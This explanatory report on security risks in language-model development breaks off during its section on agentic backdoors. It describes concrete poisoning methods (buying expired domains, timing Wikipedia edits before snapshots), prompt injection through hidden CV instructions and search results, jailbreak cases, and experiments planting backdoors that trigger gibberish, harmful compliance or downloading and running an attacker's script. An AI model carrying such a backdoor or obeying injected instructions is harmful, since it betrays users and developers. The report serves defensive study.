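# Data Poisoning, Supply Chain Attacks and Secret Leakage in Language Model Development

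## The development pipeline, the three risks and what second tier means

Data poisoning, supply chain attacks and secret leakage are three security risks in developing language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. In data poisoning, someone plants or alters text that a model learns from. In a supply chain attack, someone tampers with an outside component that the developer uses, such as a software package or a model file. Secret leakage is the exposure of a credential, such as a password or an API key (a string that lets one program use another's service). Leaked passwords and tampered software troubled developers long before language models existed. The newer problem is that a model's developer takes in a large amount of material from strangers, and people can inspect only a little of it.

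### A pipeline, stage by stage

A company might train a coding assistant from scratch and release it both as a hosted service and as a file that anyone can download. Its development pipeline is the sequence of steps from collecting data to running the finished model, plus the software and accounts those steps use. Researchers divide this sequence in different ways. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses eight stages, with separate ones for document retrieval and for tools. Seven are enough for this company: web crawl, filtering, pretraining, post-training, packaging, release and operation.

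The pipeline starts with a crawl, in which software downloads web pages, forum threads, documentation and public code, almost all of it from outside the company. Anyone who can publish a page or push code to a public repository can change what the company collects without access to its machines. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call it passive contamination when outdated facts or personal details get in by mistake, and active poisoning when an attacker chose the text to produce some later behaviour. A crawl of public code can also pick up working passwords that programmers forgot to remove.

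Next, engineers filter the data, removing duplicates, junk and personal information. Some of the filters also come from outside, as open-source libraries and ready-made classifiers, so the maintainers of those tools have some influence over what remains. So does any employee with write access to the stored data, or any intruder using that employee's account. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue of threats to AI systems, includes poisoning in storage as well as before an organisation collects the data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the scale of the corpus may dilute planted text but also makes it impossible to check everything by hand.

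Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the text in the filtered corpus. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, which store what the model learns. This stage relies on outside software, including the training framework, the packages that the framework needs (its dependencies) and the packages those need in turn. It also often runs on a rented cluster. Google calls the risk transitive because an attack on one package can affect every program that relies on it, even through many layers of dependencies. The maintainers of small libraries that the company's staff may never have heard of could therefore interfere with training.

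Many companies skip pretraining. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, notes that most applications reuse a model that someone else pretrained, which developers can get from public repositories such as Hugging Face. These companies download a model that went through every earlier stage in another organisation's pipeline.

Post-training turns the raw text predictor into an assistant, using example answers, people's preferences between answers, and rewards. The material comes from contractors who write examples, publishers of free instruction datasets, and users who click thumbs up or thumbs down. Each of them can change a little of what the model learns. An insider can change it more directly by slipping bad question-and-answer pairs into the tuning data.

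The company then packages the model's weights with loading code and a tokenizer, the file that sets how text splits into the units the model reads. The package may also include an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a larger model. These files are hard to inspect. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without altering the base weights, and that a model repository can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Google's catalogue also covers backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can write a backdoor into the definition of the network's architecture, where it can survive a full retraining. An attack at this stage could therefore come through a supplier of adapters, tokenizers or conversion tools, or from anyone inside the company who can overwrite a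 file.

At release, an automated build and release system tests the package, signs it and uploads it to a public hub. That system needs the signing key and the hub account's token, and it often runs third-party add-ons. Anyone with the token can publish under the company's name. Release also makes the company a supplier, so its customers take the same kind of risk it took when it downloaded its own training framework.

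Once the assistant is in operation, every request brings in new outside material, such as prompts, source files, web pages and tool results. The serving software has its own dependencies, and the logs record whatever customers paste in, sometimes including passwords. Customers and anyone who writes a file the assistant reads can influence its answers, though they normally can't change the weights. The maintainers of the serving software have more access, since their code runs on the same machines as the model.

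### Telling the three risks apart

The three risks are easier to tell apart by what is under attack than by the stage at which something goes wrong, because all three occur at several stages.

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately places or alters training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Google compares this to maliciously modifying an application's logic. A coding assistant, for example, might learn to suggest an insecure function whenever a project mentions a certain client. The fault is in the model's weights, so it can be present even when every program in the pipeline works correctly and every file matches its checksum. Removing it may require retraining.

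A supply chain attack targets a package, dataset or model file that the victim obtains from someone else. The harm need not involve what the model learns. For example, a tampered package can copy files off a training server without changing the model's answers. The victim has to replace the component and then find out what it did while it was running.

Secret leakage is the exposure of anything that grants access, such as a password, an API key, a token or a signing key. An engineer may leak a secret by accident, for example by pasting a key into a public repository, or an attacker may try to steal it. Moia and colleagues treat credential stealing as a separate attack strategy, carried out by phishing or malware, and they list training data and code repositories among the things a stolen login can give access to. The remedy is to rotate the credential, which means revoking it and issuing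 a new one.

The word "poisoning" causes some confusion. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that the term is insufficient alone, because attackers can poison pretraining data, a retrieval index, tool descriptions or monitoring logs, and each calls for a different response. "Model poisoning" can also mean editing a model's weights directly. If an attacker edits the weights in a model file that a company then downloads, the case belongs with supply chain attacks, because the training data was not changed.

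### Cases on the boundary

Suppose the company downloads a free dataset of coding exercises from a public hub, and someone has poisoned it. This is data poisoning delivered through the supply chain, because the attack targets both the behaviour the model learns and the component the company receives. Reference works classify it differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers the poisoning of generative models in its chapter on supply chain attacks. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, also counts third-party training data as part of the supply chain in *LLM05*, the supply chain entry in an early edition of its list for language models. Google separates training data from the rest of the supply chain,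 with one entry for training data and another for code, dependencies and weights.

For someone defending the pipeline, how this dataset is classified matters less than the two checks it needs. Verifying the signature can confirm that the file is the one its publisher released. Someone also has to examine the data, because the publisher may have been dishonest or may never have looked at the contents. A poisoned web page in the crawl is a simpler case, since there is usually no signed release to verify and defenders can only check the content.

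Suppose a programmer commits an API key to a public repository, the crawl picks it up, and the assistant recites it to a user two years later. This is secret leakage caused by memorisation, a model's retention of specific training text. It isn't poisoning, because nobody planted the key to change the model's behaviour. The victim may have no connection to the company. The key's owner can make the memorised string worthless by rotating the key, with no retraining needed, but the company still has a model that recites training text. Secrets can also leak from a running system in ways unrelated to training. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that a defence against memorisation does not stop a retrieval system from giving documents to the wrong people.

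In the last case, a thief steals the company's publishing token and uses it to upload a malicious package. The incident begins as secret leakage at the company and becomes a supply chain attack on its customers, who trusted the component. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* covers this route, in which an attacker takes over a supplier's account on a model repository. If the company deletes the package before revoking the token, the thief can upload another. The package may also collect keys from every machine that installs it, and those keys give access to more accounts. If the thief had replaced a training dataset instead, the incident would have involved all three risks.

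### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers commonly classify harms by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read a piece of information. Integrity means that data, software and behaviour stay as their owners intended. Availability means that a system works when its users need it.

Secret leakage starts as a failure of confidentiality, but a thief can then use a stolen key to alter or delete things. Data poisoning is mainly a failure of integrity. Vassilev and colleagues also list it under availability, which makes sense if the attacker only wants to make the model worse, and they list backdoor poisoning under privacy too.

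Supply chain attacks don't fit into a single category, because a malicious component can do whatever the machine running it allows. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang matched attack families to eight security objectives (confidentiality, integrity, availability, safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and control over agents). They marked supply chain compromise against every objective except fairness, and poisoning against integrity, safety and fairness. Moia and colleagues classify each threat by its main damage, so software dependencies appear twice, under integrity when an attacker tampers with them during development and under confidentiality when an attacker uses them to steal data from a running system.

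### Prompt injection and the second tier

Rankings of language model risks usually begin with prompt injection rather than the three risks in this report. Prompt injection is text that, when a running model reads it, makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides an instruction in their CV, and the model approves them for interview. For the coding assistant, the hidden instruction could be in a comment in a source file.

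This happens because a model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, wherever that text came from. Database software had a similar-looking flaw, SQL injection, which programmers fixed with queries that keep commands and values apart. David C thinks there may never be an equivalent fix for language models, and advises developers to limit what the system can do once an attacker has confused it.

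Poisoning acts on training, whereas prompt injection acts on a model that is already running. Someone who poisons a web crawl has to get the text in before training, hope that it survives the filters and wait for a release. Someone attempting an injection may find out in seconds whether it worked, and can try again. But poisoned behaviour sits in the weights and can reach every user whose input contains the trigger, while an injection normally affects only the sessions that read the text, unless the assistant saves it to long-term memory. Google makes the model's creators alone responsible for mitigating poisoning, but shares responsibility for mitigating prompt injection between the creators and the businesses that build on their models.

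Retrieval makes data poisoning somewhat harder to define. Many assistants search a store of documents and add the results to the prompt. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a vendor's summary of OWASP's latest list, the poisoning entry now extends to such stores. Under the narrower definition, which covers only training data, a document planted in the store isn't data poisoning. It doesn't change the model's weights, and deleting it removes the attacker's text from the system.

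"Second tier" is an informal term for a risk that is urgent enough to need dedicated controls but is usually ranked below prompt injection. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 ranking, based on practitioners' votes and incident records, places sensitive information disclosure second, supply chain fourth, and data and model poisoning fifth. The disclosure entry covers credentials, among other data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

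The second-tier label therefore fits supply chain attacks and poisoning well enough, but leaked secrets rank higher, though only as part of a broad entry. The previous version of that entry, OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, grouped security credentials with health records, financial details and legal documents, so it is hard to say where credentials would rank alone. Other methods produce different rankings. On a standard ten-point severity scale, Moia and colleagues gave 7.5 to the exploitation of a model's dependencies, 5.8 to the theft of API keys and 4.2 to training data poisoning, but warned that the scores reflect their own interpretation.

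## Controlling what enters the pretraining data

Anyone who wants to poison a pretraining corpus first has to get text into it. The simplest way is to publish a page and hope it gets collected. Most early poisoning researchers assumed the attacker could already edit the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways for an outsider to get text into a corpus without relying on luck.

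### Changed links and timed edits

Many large datasets contain links to content instead of the content itself. LAION-5B, for example, consists of five billion image addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the images would raise problems of cost, privacy and copyright. Anyone who wants the images has to download them, perhaps years after the curators looked at them. In the meantime some domains expire, and whoever buys one can put different content at the same addresses. This is called split-view poisoning because the curator and the later user see different content. The buyer doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, since every download after the purchase picks up the new content.

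Carlini and colleagues looked for expired domains in ten such datasets in 2022. By buying $1,000 worth of them, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, or about 40,000 images in LAION's case. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released because some of its domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting it.

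To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the team bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served only an error page. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the total) and trained an image model on it. The attack succeeded for 60% of the images they wanted the model to mislabel.

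All of this concerns images with captions, so it matters for language models that also learn from images. Large text collections usually come as finished files, so expired domains are less of a risk for a company that trains only on text.

Attackers can also poison a dataset published as periodic snapshots by editing a page just before it is copied, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. Wikipedia, for example, forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time would probably miss the copy. But the copying job goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict roughly when it will reach a given article. An edit made just before then stays in that copy permanently, even if an editor reverts it on the live site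 ten minutes later.

The researchers estimated the attack's success rate without making any edits, by comparing predicted copying times with 18 months of edit records. A planted edit works only if it is still in the article when the article is copied. The researchers could usually predict the copying time to within an hour, and about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. They estimated that, with the best timing, 6.5% of planted edits to English Wikipedia would be copied, averaged over all articles. Across 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so their timing is easier to predict, and multilingual models tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

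The researchers acknowledge that rate limits and bans would stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia in practice. An attacker targeting only a few dozen articles wouldn't need to poison that much, and could try again at every snapshot.

The dataset maintainers responded, and six of the ten datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to the most popular download tool, which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. But the checks are optional for LAION-400M, and three large datasets released after the paper had no hashes.

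Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning problem. Two years later, *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, still described the snapshots as being taken at known times.

Peer reviewers objected that these attacks work only when nobody uses standard integrity checks. The researchers replied that nobody had used such checks for any large dataset of the past decade. They had also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison them, and found none.

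### Cases outside the laboratory

Reported cases are harder to interpret than experiments, because a chatbot that repeats a planted claim may have learned it in training or found it through live search. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes someone who spent 20 minutes writing a made-up web page about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating its claims. That is much too fast for training, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search, even though Schneier's title refers to training data.

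The best-known claim about poisoned training data concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported what they considered a real case of data poisoning. Pliny is a pseudonymous author of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and publishes jailbreaks for more than 25 models in a public code repository. A short request that mentioned Pliny's username got R1 to drop its restrictions. Figueroa and Pliny said this worked without a live internet connection, and concluded that R1 must have learned the jailbreaks from the repository during training.

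If search really was off, live retrieval can't explain the result, and training is a plausible explanation, since public repositories are an ordinary source of training data. Figueroa and Pliny's claim could well be right, but it is still a guess, because they offer no evidence from DeepSeek's training data and don't show R1 reciting anything from the repository. They also don't report trying the same request with a made-up username, which would have helped to show whether the repository mattered or R1 would have complied without it.

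Pliny's other well-known trick clearly did use retrieval. The Stack reported that Pliny had jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max through its search tool, which fetched instructions Pliny had put online months earlier. By the definitions used here, this is prompt injection, though some observers called this one poisoning too. Switching off search would have stopped it.

The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages, works on a far larger scale. According to a NewsGuard report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the network has 150 domains aimed at 49 countries and published 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories 33% of the time.

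*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, disputes this. In April 2025, the researchers sent 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each prompt and testing from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning that the claim was unverified. Almost all the citations came in response to very narrow questions, on topics that hardly anyone except Pravda had written about. The researchers call such topics data voids, and think they explain the results better than deliberate manipulation does. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

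That is a fair criticism of the 33% figure. But these chatbots were connected to search engines, and any Pravda links in their answers probably came from searches. The study is therefore weak evidence about training in either direction.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) gives more direct evidence about training data. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl collects around two billion items, so even if all 40,000 articles had been in one crawl, they would have made up about 0.002% of it.

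No suitable open model was recent enough to have learned from those articles, so DFRLab tested older propaganda on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training data ended in December 2023. When given the opening sentence of a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Common Crawl had archived many sites in a pro-China network without their text, because their pages loaded it with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run.

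The tests show that propaganda can get into a model's weights, but that a large presence in the archive doesn't guarantee it. A model that can recite an article also doesn't necessarily repeat its claims when someone asks an ordinary question. The tests therefore don't establish DFRLab's conclusion that Pravda's articles will almost certainly skew future models.

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, is an open attempt at sabotage. Futurism describes it as a project, reportedly run by AI company employees, to trick those companies' crawlers into collecting bad training data. Website owners take part by adding links that lead crawlers to the poisoned material, according to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*. Most of the text imitates technical documentation, as *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) notes, and the service also produces code, which makes it especially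 relevant to developers of coding assistants.

The campaign's effect on any released model is unknown, but it shows that an attacker may not need to build a network of websites, because volunteers will lend theirs. There are many potential volunteers. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning gained 46,000 followers in its first months. The one success in that report is a false story about Donald Trump dying of rabies that appeared in DuckDuckGo's AI search summary, which again looks like a result of retrieval.

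### What each control stops

Two sets of official guidance describe what governments expect of developers. The 2025 NSA document lists ten general practices, then gives separate advice for lists of links, scheduled snapshots and open web crawls. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) expanded its guide to AI supply chains in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries.

NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, New Zealand's copy of that guide, cites joint reporting on AI data security as confirmation that attackers are already poisoning training data. The joint guidance on that subject, an NSA document, explains how poisoning works and how much it costs but names no incident. Developers should take the advice seriously without assuming that governments have published proof of such attacks.

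The first control is the choice of sources. Both guides recommend using trusted sources wherever possible, and the NSA advises organisations that lack the resources to vet a web crawl not to use one. For the coding assistant, this could mean taking documentation directly from the projects that wrote it and leaving out anonymous mirrors and forums. An attacker who controls only a new website then can't get text into the training data.

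It is hard to collect enough training text from a list of approved sites. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters needs about 11 trillion tokens. Reputable sites also pass on material from unreliable ones. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda links among Wikipedia's sources. The owner of an established site can also join Poison Fountain at any time.

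For open crawls, the NSA suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites. This would stop a lone poisoned page, but a network with 150 domains could easily pass the test. The test would also reject the only correct explanation of an obscure software bug if it appeared on just one programmer's blog.

To defend against split-view poisoning, the curator records a hash of each item when first collecting it, and the downloader discards any item that no longer matches its hash. The same hashes reveal whether an intruder or an employee has since altered the stored corpus.

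Checking images against their original hashes can discard many harmless ones, because websites change their files for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues rechecked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images and found 2.9 million still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, perhaps often only through resizing. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a different image that still matches. Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older datasets had included hashes for years, but nearly all the download scripts people used ignored them.

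A hash, like the signature on a downloaded dataset, proves that text has not changed, but not that it is harmless. NCSC-NZ warns that such checks don't cover changes made before publication. If someone poisons a page before it is crawled, the developer records a valid hash of the poisoned text.

For the same reason, hashes can't stop frontrunning, since the bad edit is part of the official snapshot. Carlini and colleagues calculated that copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from a randomly timed edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in that time, since editors make about half of their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day. A developer who can't change Wikipedia's procedure could get a similar effect by checking the snapshot against the later edit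 history. The data would be slightly older, and a subtle edit to an article that nobody watches would still get through.

Provenance records show where each document came from, when the developer collected it and what happened to it afterwards. The NSA recommends keeping them in a signed database that allows additions but no silent changes, and having whoever makes a revision sign it. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the data. These measures make it hard for an insider to tamper unnoticed, but they require extra storage and a new entry for every lasting change.

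Provenance records mostly help against outsiders after their data has been collected. If a domain turns out to be malicious, the company can find everything it took from that domain and remove it before the next training run. This doesn't undo what a finished model has already learned, and an accurate record of where a page came from doesn't show whether its contents are safe. A company that downloads a pretrained model has to rely on its supplier's records. The NSA advises it to ask for certification that the training data contained no known compromised material, but this doesn't cover anything the supplier failed to notice.

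Deduplication removes repeated text, including near-copies. It works against mass publishing, where an attacker relies on a model seeing the same article many times. DFRLab thinks repetition is probably why Llama could recite the RT article. But Meta deduplicates its data, so either some copies got through or the model needed fewer copies than DFRLab supposes.

Finding near-copies in a huge corpus takes a lot of computing, and the matching can miss real copies or flag texts that aren't copies. An attacker can also try to evade it by having a language model word each copy differently. Deduplication conflicts with the NSA's advice on consensus because it removes the evidence that a claim appeared on many sites. A developer who wants to use both has to count the sites before deduplicating.

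Filters screen the text itself. Quality filters drop pages that resemble spam or gibberish, and anomaly detectors flag items that differ statistically from the rest. The NSA recommends anomaly detection before training, and NCSC-NZ advises keeping outside data on isolated systems until automated tests have scanned it. These checks catch careless poisoning but also remove legitimate text. Carlini and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that filters can erase the experiences of marginalised people.

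Poison that reads like normal text is much harder to detect. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether three anomaly detectors and a language model judge could find poisoned fine-tuning examples. Most of the set-ups found none of them, because the examples looked like ordinary, relevant answers. The result may not carry over exactly to pretraining, but a web crawl is more varied than fine-tuning data, which makes poison easier to hide. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Model Supply Chain* that some automatic selection methods prefer text that models are uncertain about, so an attacker can even write poison that those methods will choose.

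Filtering pretraining data for good writing won't remove well-written propaganda. Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* reports that documents from domains linked to Pravda made up 30 per million of the high-quality portion of Nemotron, a curated NVIDIA dataset, and 2 per million of its low-quality portion. But Brandizzi's counts for the same domains in Common Crawl go back to 2013, and only about 2.68% of those documents qualified as hardcore propaganda. The list may have included some ordinary news sites and, if so, the filter was right to rate many of the pages highly.

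Developers can test a filter before relying on it, using a design like that of *Anti-AI in the Wild*. The paper ran Poison Fountain's output through pretraining filters one at a time to see which property of a document got it removed. For comparison, it used 2,000 pieces of real technical documentation of similar length, and it also paired poisoned documents from three published attacks with their clean originals. Without such comparisons, a filter that rejects all technical documentation would look excellent at detecting Poison Fountain.

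The NSA calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and doesn't prescribe a method, but it says developers should ideally be able to describe their filters and show test results.

The last control limits how much any one source may contribute. This stops a single domain or repository owner from flooding the corpus. But it also cuts text from large, reliable sources, so the developer needs to exempt some of them, and an attacker will try to get into the exempt sites. The limit fails if the attacker spreads the text across many domains, as the Pravda network does, unless the developer can tell that the domains are connected.

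Limiting each source to 0.01% of a corpus of a billion documents still allows 100,000 documents from one source. The NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poison, provided the poisoned examples are few. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, found that an attack needs about the same number of documents however large the corpus is. If so, extra clean data gives little protection, and the limit should be a fixed number of documents instead of a percentage.

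## Estimating how much poisoned text is enough

To set a limit like that, a developer needs to estimate how much poison it takes to change a model. Researchers can only find out by poisoning their own models, and there have been few attempts because each measurement requires pretraining a model from scratch. Three teams have done it on a substantial scale since 2024. They planted different behaviours and measured success in different ways, so their best-known numbers (0.1% of the data, 250 documents, 92.7% success) are easy to misread when compared.

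### Why researchers started with percentages

Early researchers stated the size of an attack as a percentage of the training data. This was a natural choice because they could calculate it by multiplying a source's share of the data by the fraction of that source an attacker controls. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) did this for Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open model. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, so an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the corpus through Wikipedia alone. A percentage also fits the common assumption that clean text dilutes poison.

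Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison planted during pretraining would still affect a finished chatbot. They trained OLMo-style models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, and then with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better.

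The team tried four attacks, each in its own set of models. One made the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared, and after post-training it still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Another made the model repeat its prompt, which might contain private instructions. In all but the smallest models, this leaked more text than a known hand-written extraction attack did from clean models. A third attack, which also persisted through post-training, had no trigger and biased the model's answers for all users, for example towards one printer brand or a false claim about which of two historical figures was born first.

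The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive. Its trigger often made the answers incoherent, but the researchers found no consistent sign that it made them less safe than an unpoisoned model's. The other three "survived" in the sense that the researchers could measure a difference from an unpoisoned model, which is a fairly low standard.

Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller doses, but only for their strongest attack, gibberish. It was clearly effective at doses of 0.001% of the data (one million tokens) and above. The lowest dose they tried was 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens.

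Every model in the experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens. The results therefore can't show whether the percentage of poisoned text mattered or the amount. The difference is important to companies because larger models normally train on more text. In the 11-trillion-token corpus mentioned earlier, 0.1% would be 11 billion tokens, which few attackers could hope to plant. The largest models are therefore the hardest to poison if the percentage matters, but their extra training text doesn't protect them if only the amount does.

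### Testing a fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues designed their experiment, published in October 2025, to separate the two. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of compute. The smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

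The planted behaviour was Zhang's gibberish attack. Anthropic, an AI company, ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It explains that gibberish is practical to study because researchers can measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors, such as one that produces insecure code, only show up reliably after further training.

To detect gibberish automatically, the team used perplexity, a measure of how hard a piece of text is to predict. For a text of N tokens, it is

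perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token given the tokens before it) )

where p is the probability that a model assigns to each token. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20, as though the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Ordinary prose scores low and random tokens score very high.

The researchers took 300 excerpts that the models hadn't trained on and had each model continue them with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably worse beyond that point. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was well above 50 for every model size and over 200 by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed at every size.

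The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, or about one token in 620,000, and 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's. The attack worked on both models, even though the percentages differ by a factor of more than 20.

The timing of the attacks supports the same conclusion. Attacks began to succeed after training on about the same number of poisoned documents across the different amounts of clean data tested. In Anthropic's charts, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models start producing gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest model after roughly 150 to 250. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 100 documents as a safe amount, because the larger models may have been only a few documents short of learning the backdoor.

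These figures also fit Zhang's reasonably well. Zhang's lowest clearly effective dose was one million tokens, and Souly's was 420,000. The documents differed in length and format, and Zhang tested after post-training while Souly tested before it, so closer agreement would be surprising.

### What moves the threshold

Souly and colleagues then checked whether the result depended on gibberish or on how they had mixed in the poison. To save money, they used Pythia, an open model whose developers published saved copies from throughout its training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. They measured attack success as the share of triggered continuations that changed language. Across runs in which poison made up from 0.1% to 5% of the training data, the success rate again followed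 the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

A model trains on examples in batches and adjusts its weights once per batch. When batches held many poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour, perhaps because learning it takes a certain number of separate adjustments. This finding is of little help to defenders, since a real attacker's pages would probably be scattered through the corpus.

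The amount of clean text a model had already been trained on made no difference. The team took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through training, from halfway and from just before the end, and trained each on batches containing only poisoned examples. All three had learned the backdoor after four batches of 1,024, or about 4,000 poisoned examples. So 250 isn't a universal number even within this paper, although using only poisoned examples is an inefficient way to implant a backdoor.

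Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor, but slowly. The language-switching attack worked almost every time at first, then weakened over at least 1,700 further training steps. The speed depended on how the team had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and didn't try to derive a rule. The clean training also helped the attacker by making the backdoor harder to find by accident. Just after poisoning, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes set off the switch, but most of these false alarms soon disappeared.

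Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much better. When the team taught the poisoned Pythia to answer German questions in English, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. But the team knew which behaviour to train against, which a real developer usually wouldn't.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, where the datasets are far smaller. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They fitted a curve to the results:

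success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation, so the exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously. But a hundredfold increase in clean data clearly buys very little.

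They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The language-switching backdoor's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The developer's choice of learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights, had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. Across the rates they tried, the number of poisoned examples needed ranged from 20 at the highest to 90 at the lowest.

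### A backdoor that runs commands

A coding assistant with access to a programmer's machine could do more harm than a chatbot that produces gibberish, and Souly and colleagues left open whether an attacker could plant harmful behaviour of that kind with so little poisoned text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, 0.1% of which was poison.

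The team then trained each model, using only clean data, to act as an agent that works through a command line. The training included supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The planted behaviour was to write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Since the attacker controls the script, they could change what it does long after the model's release.

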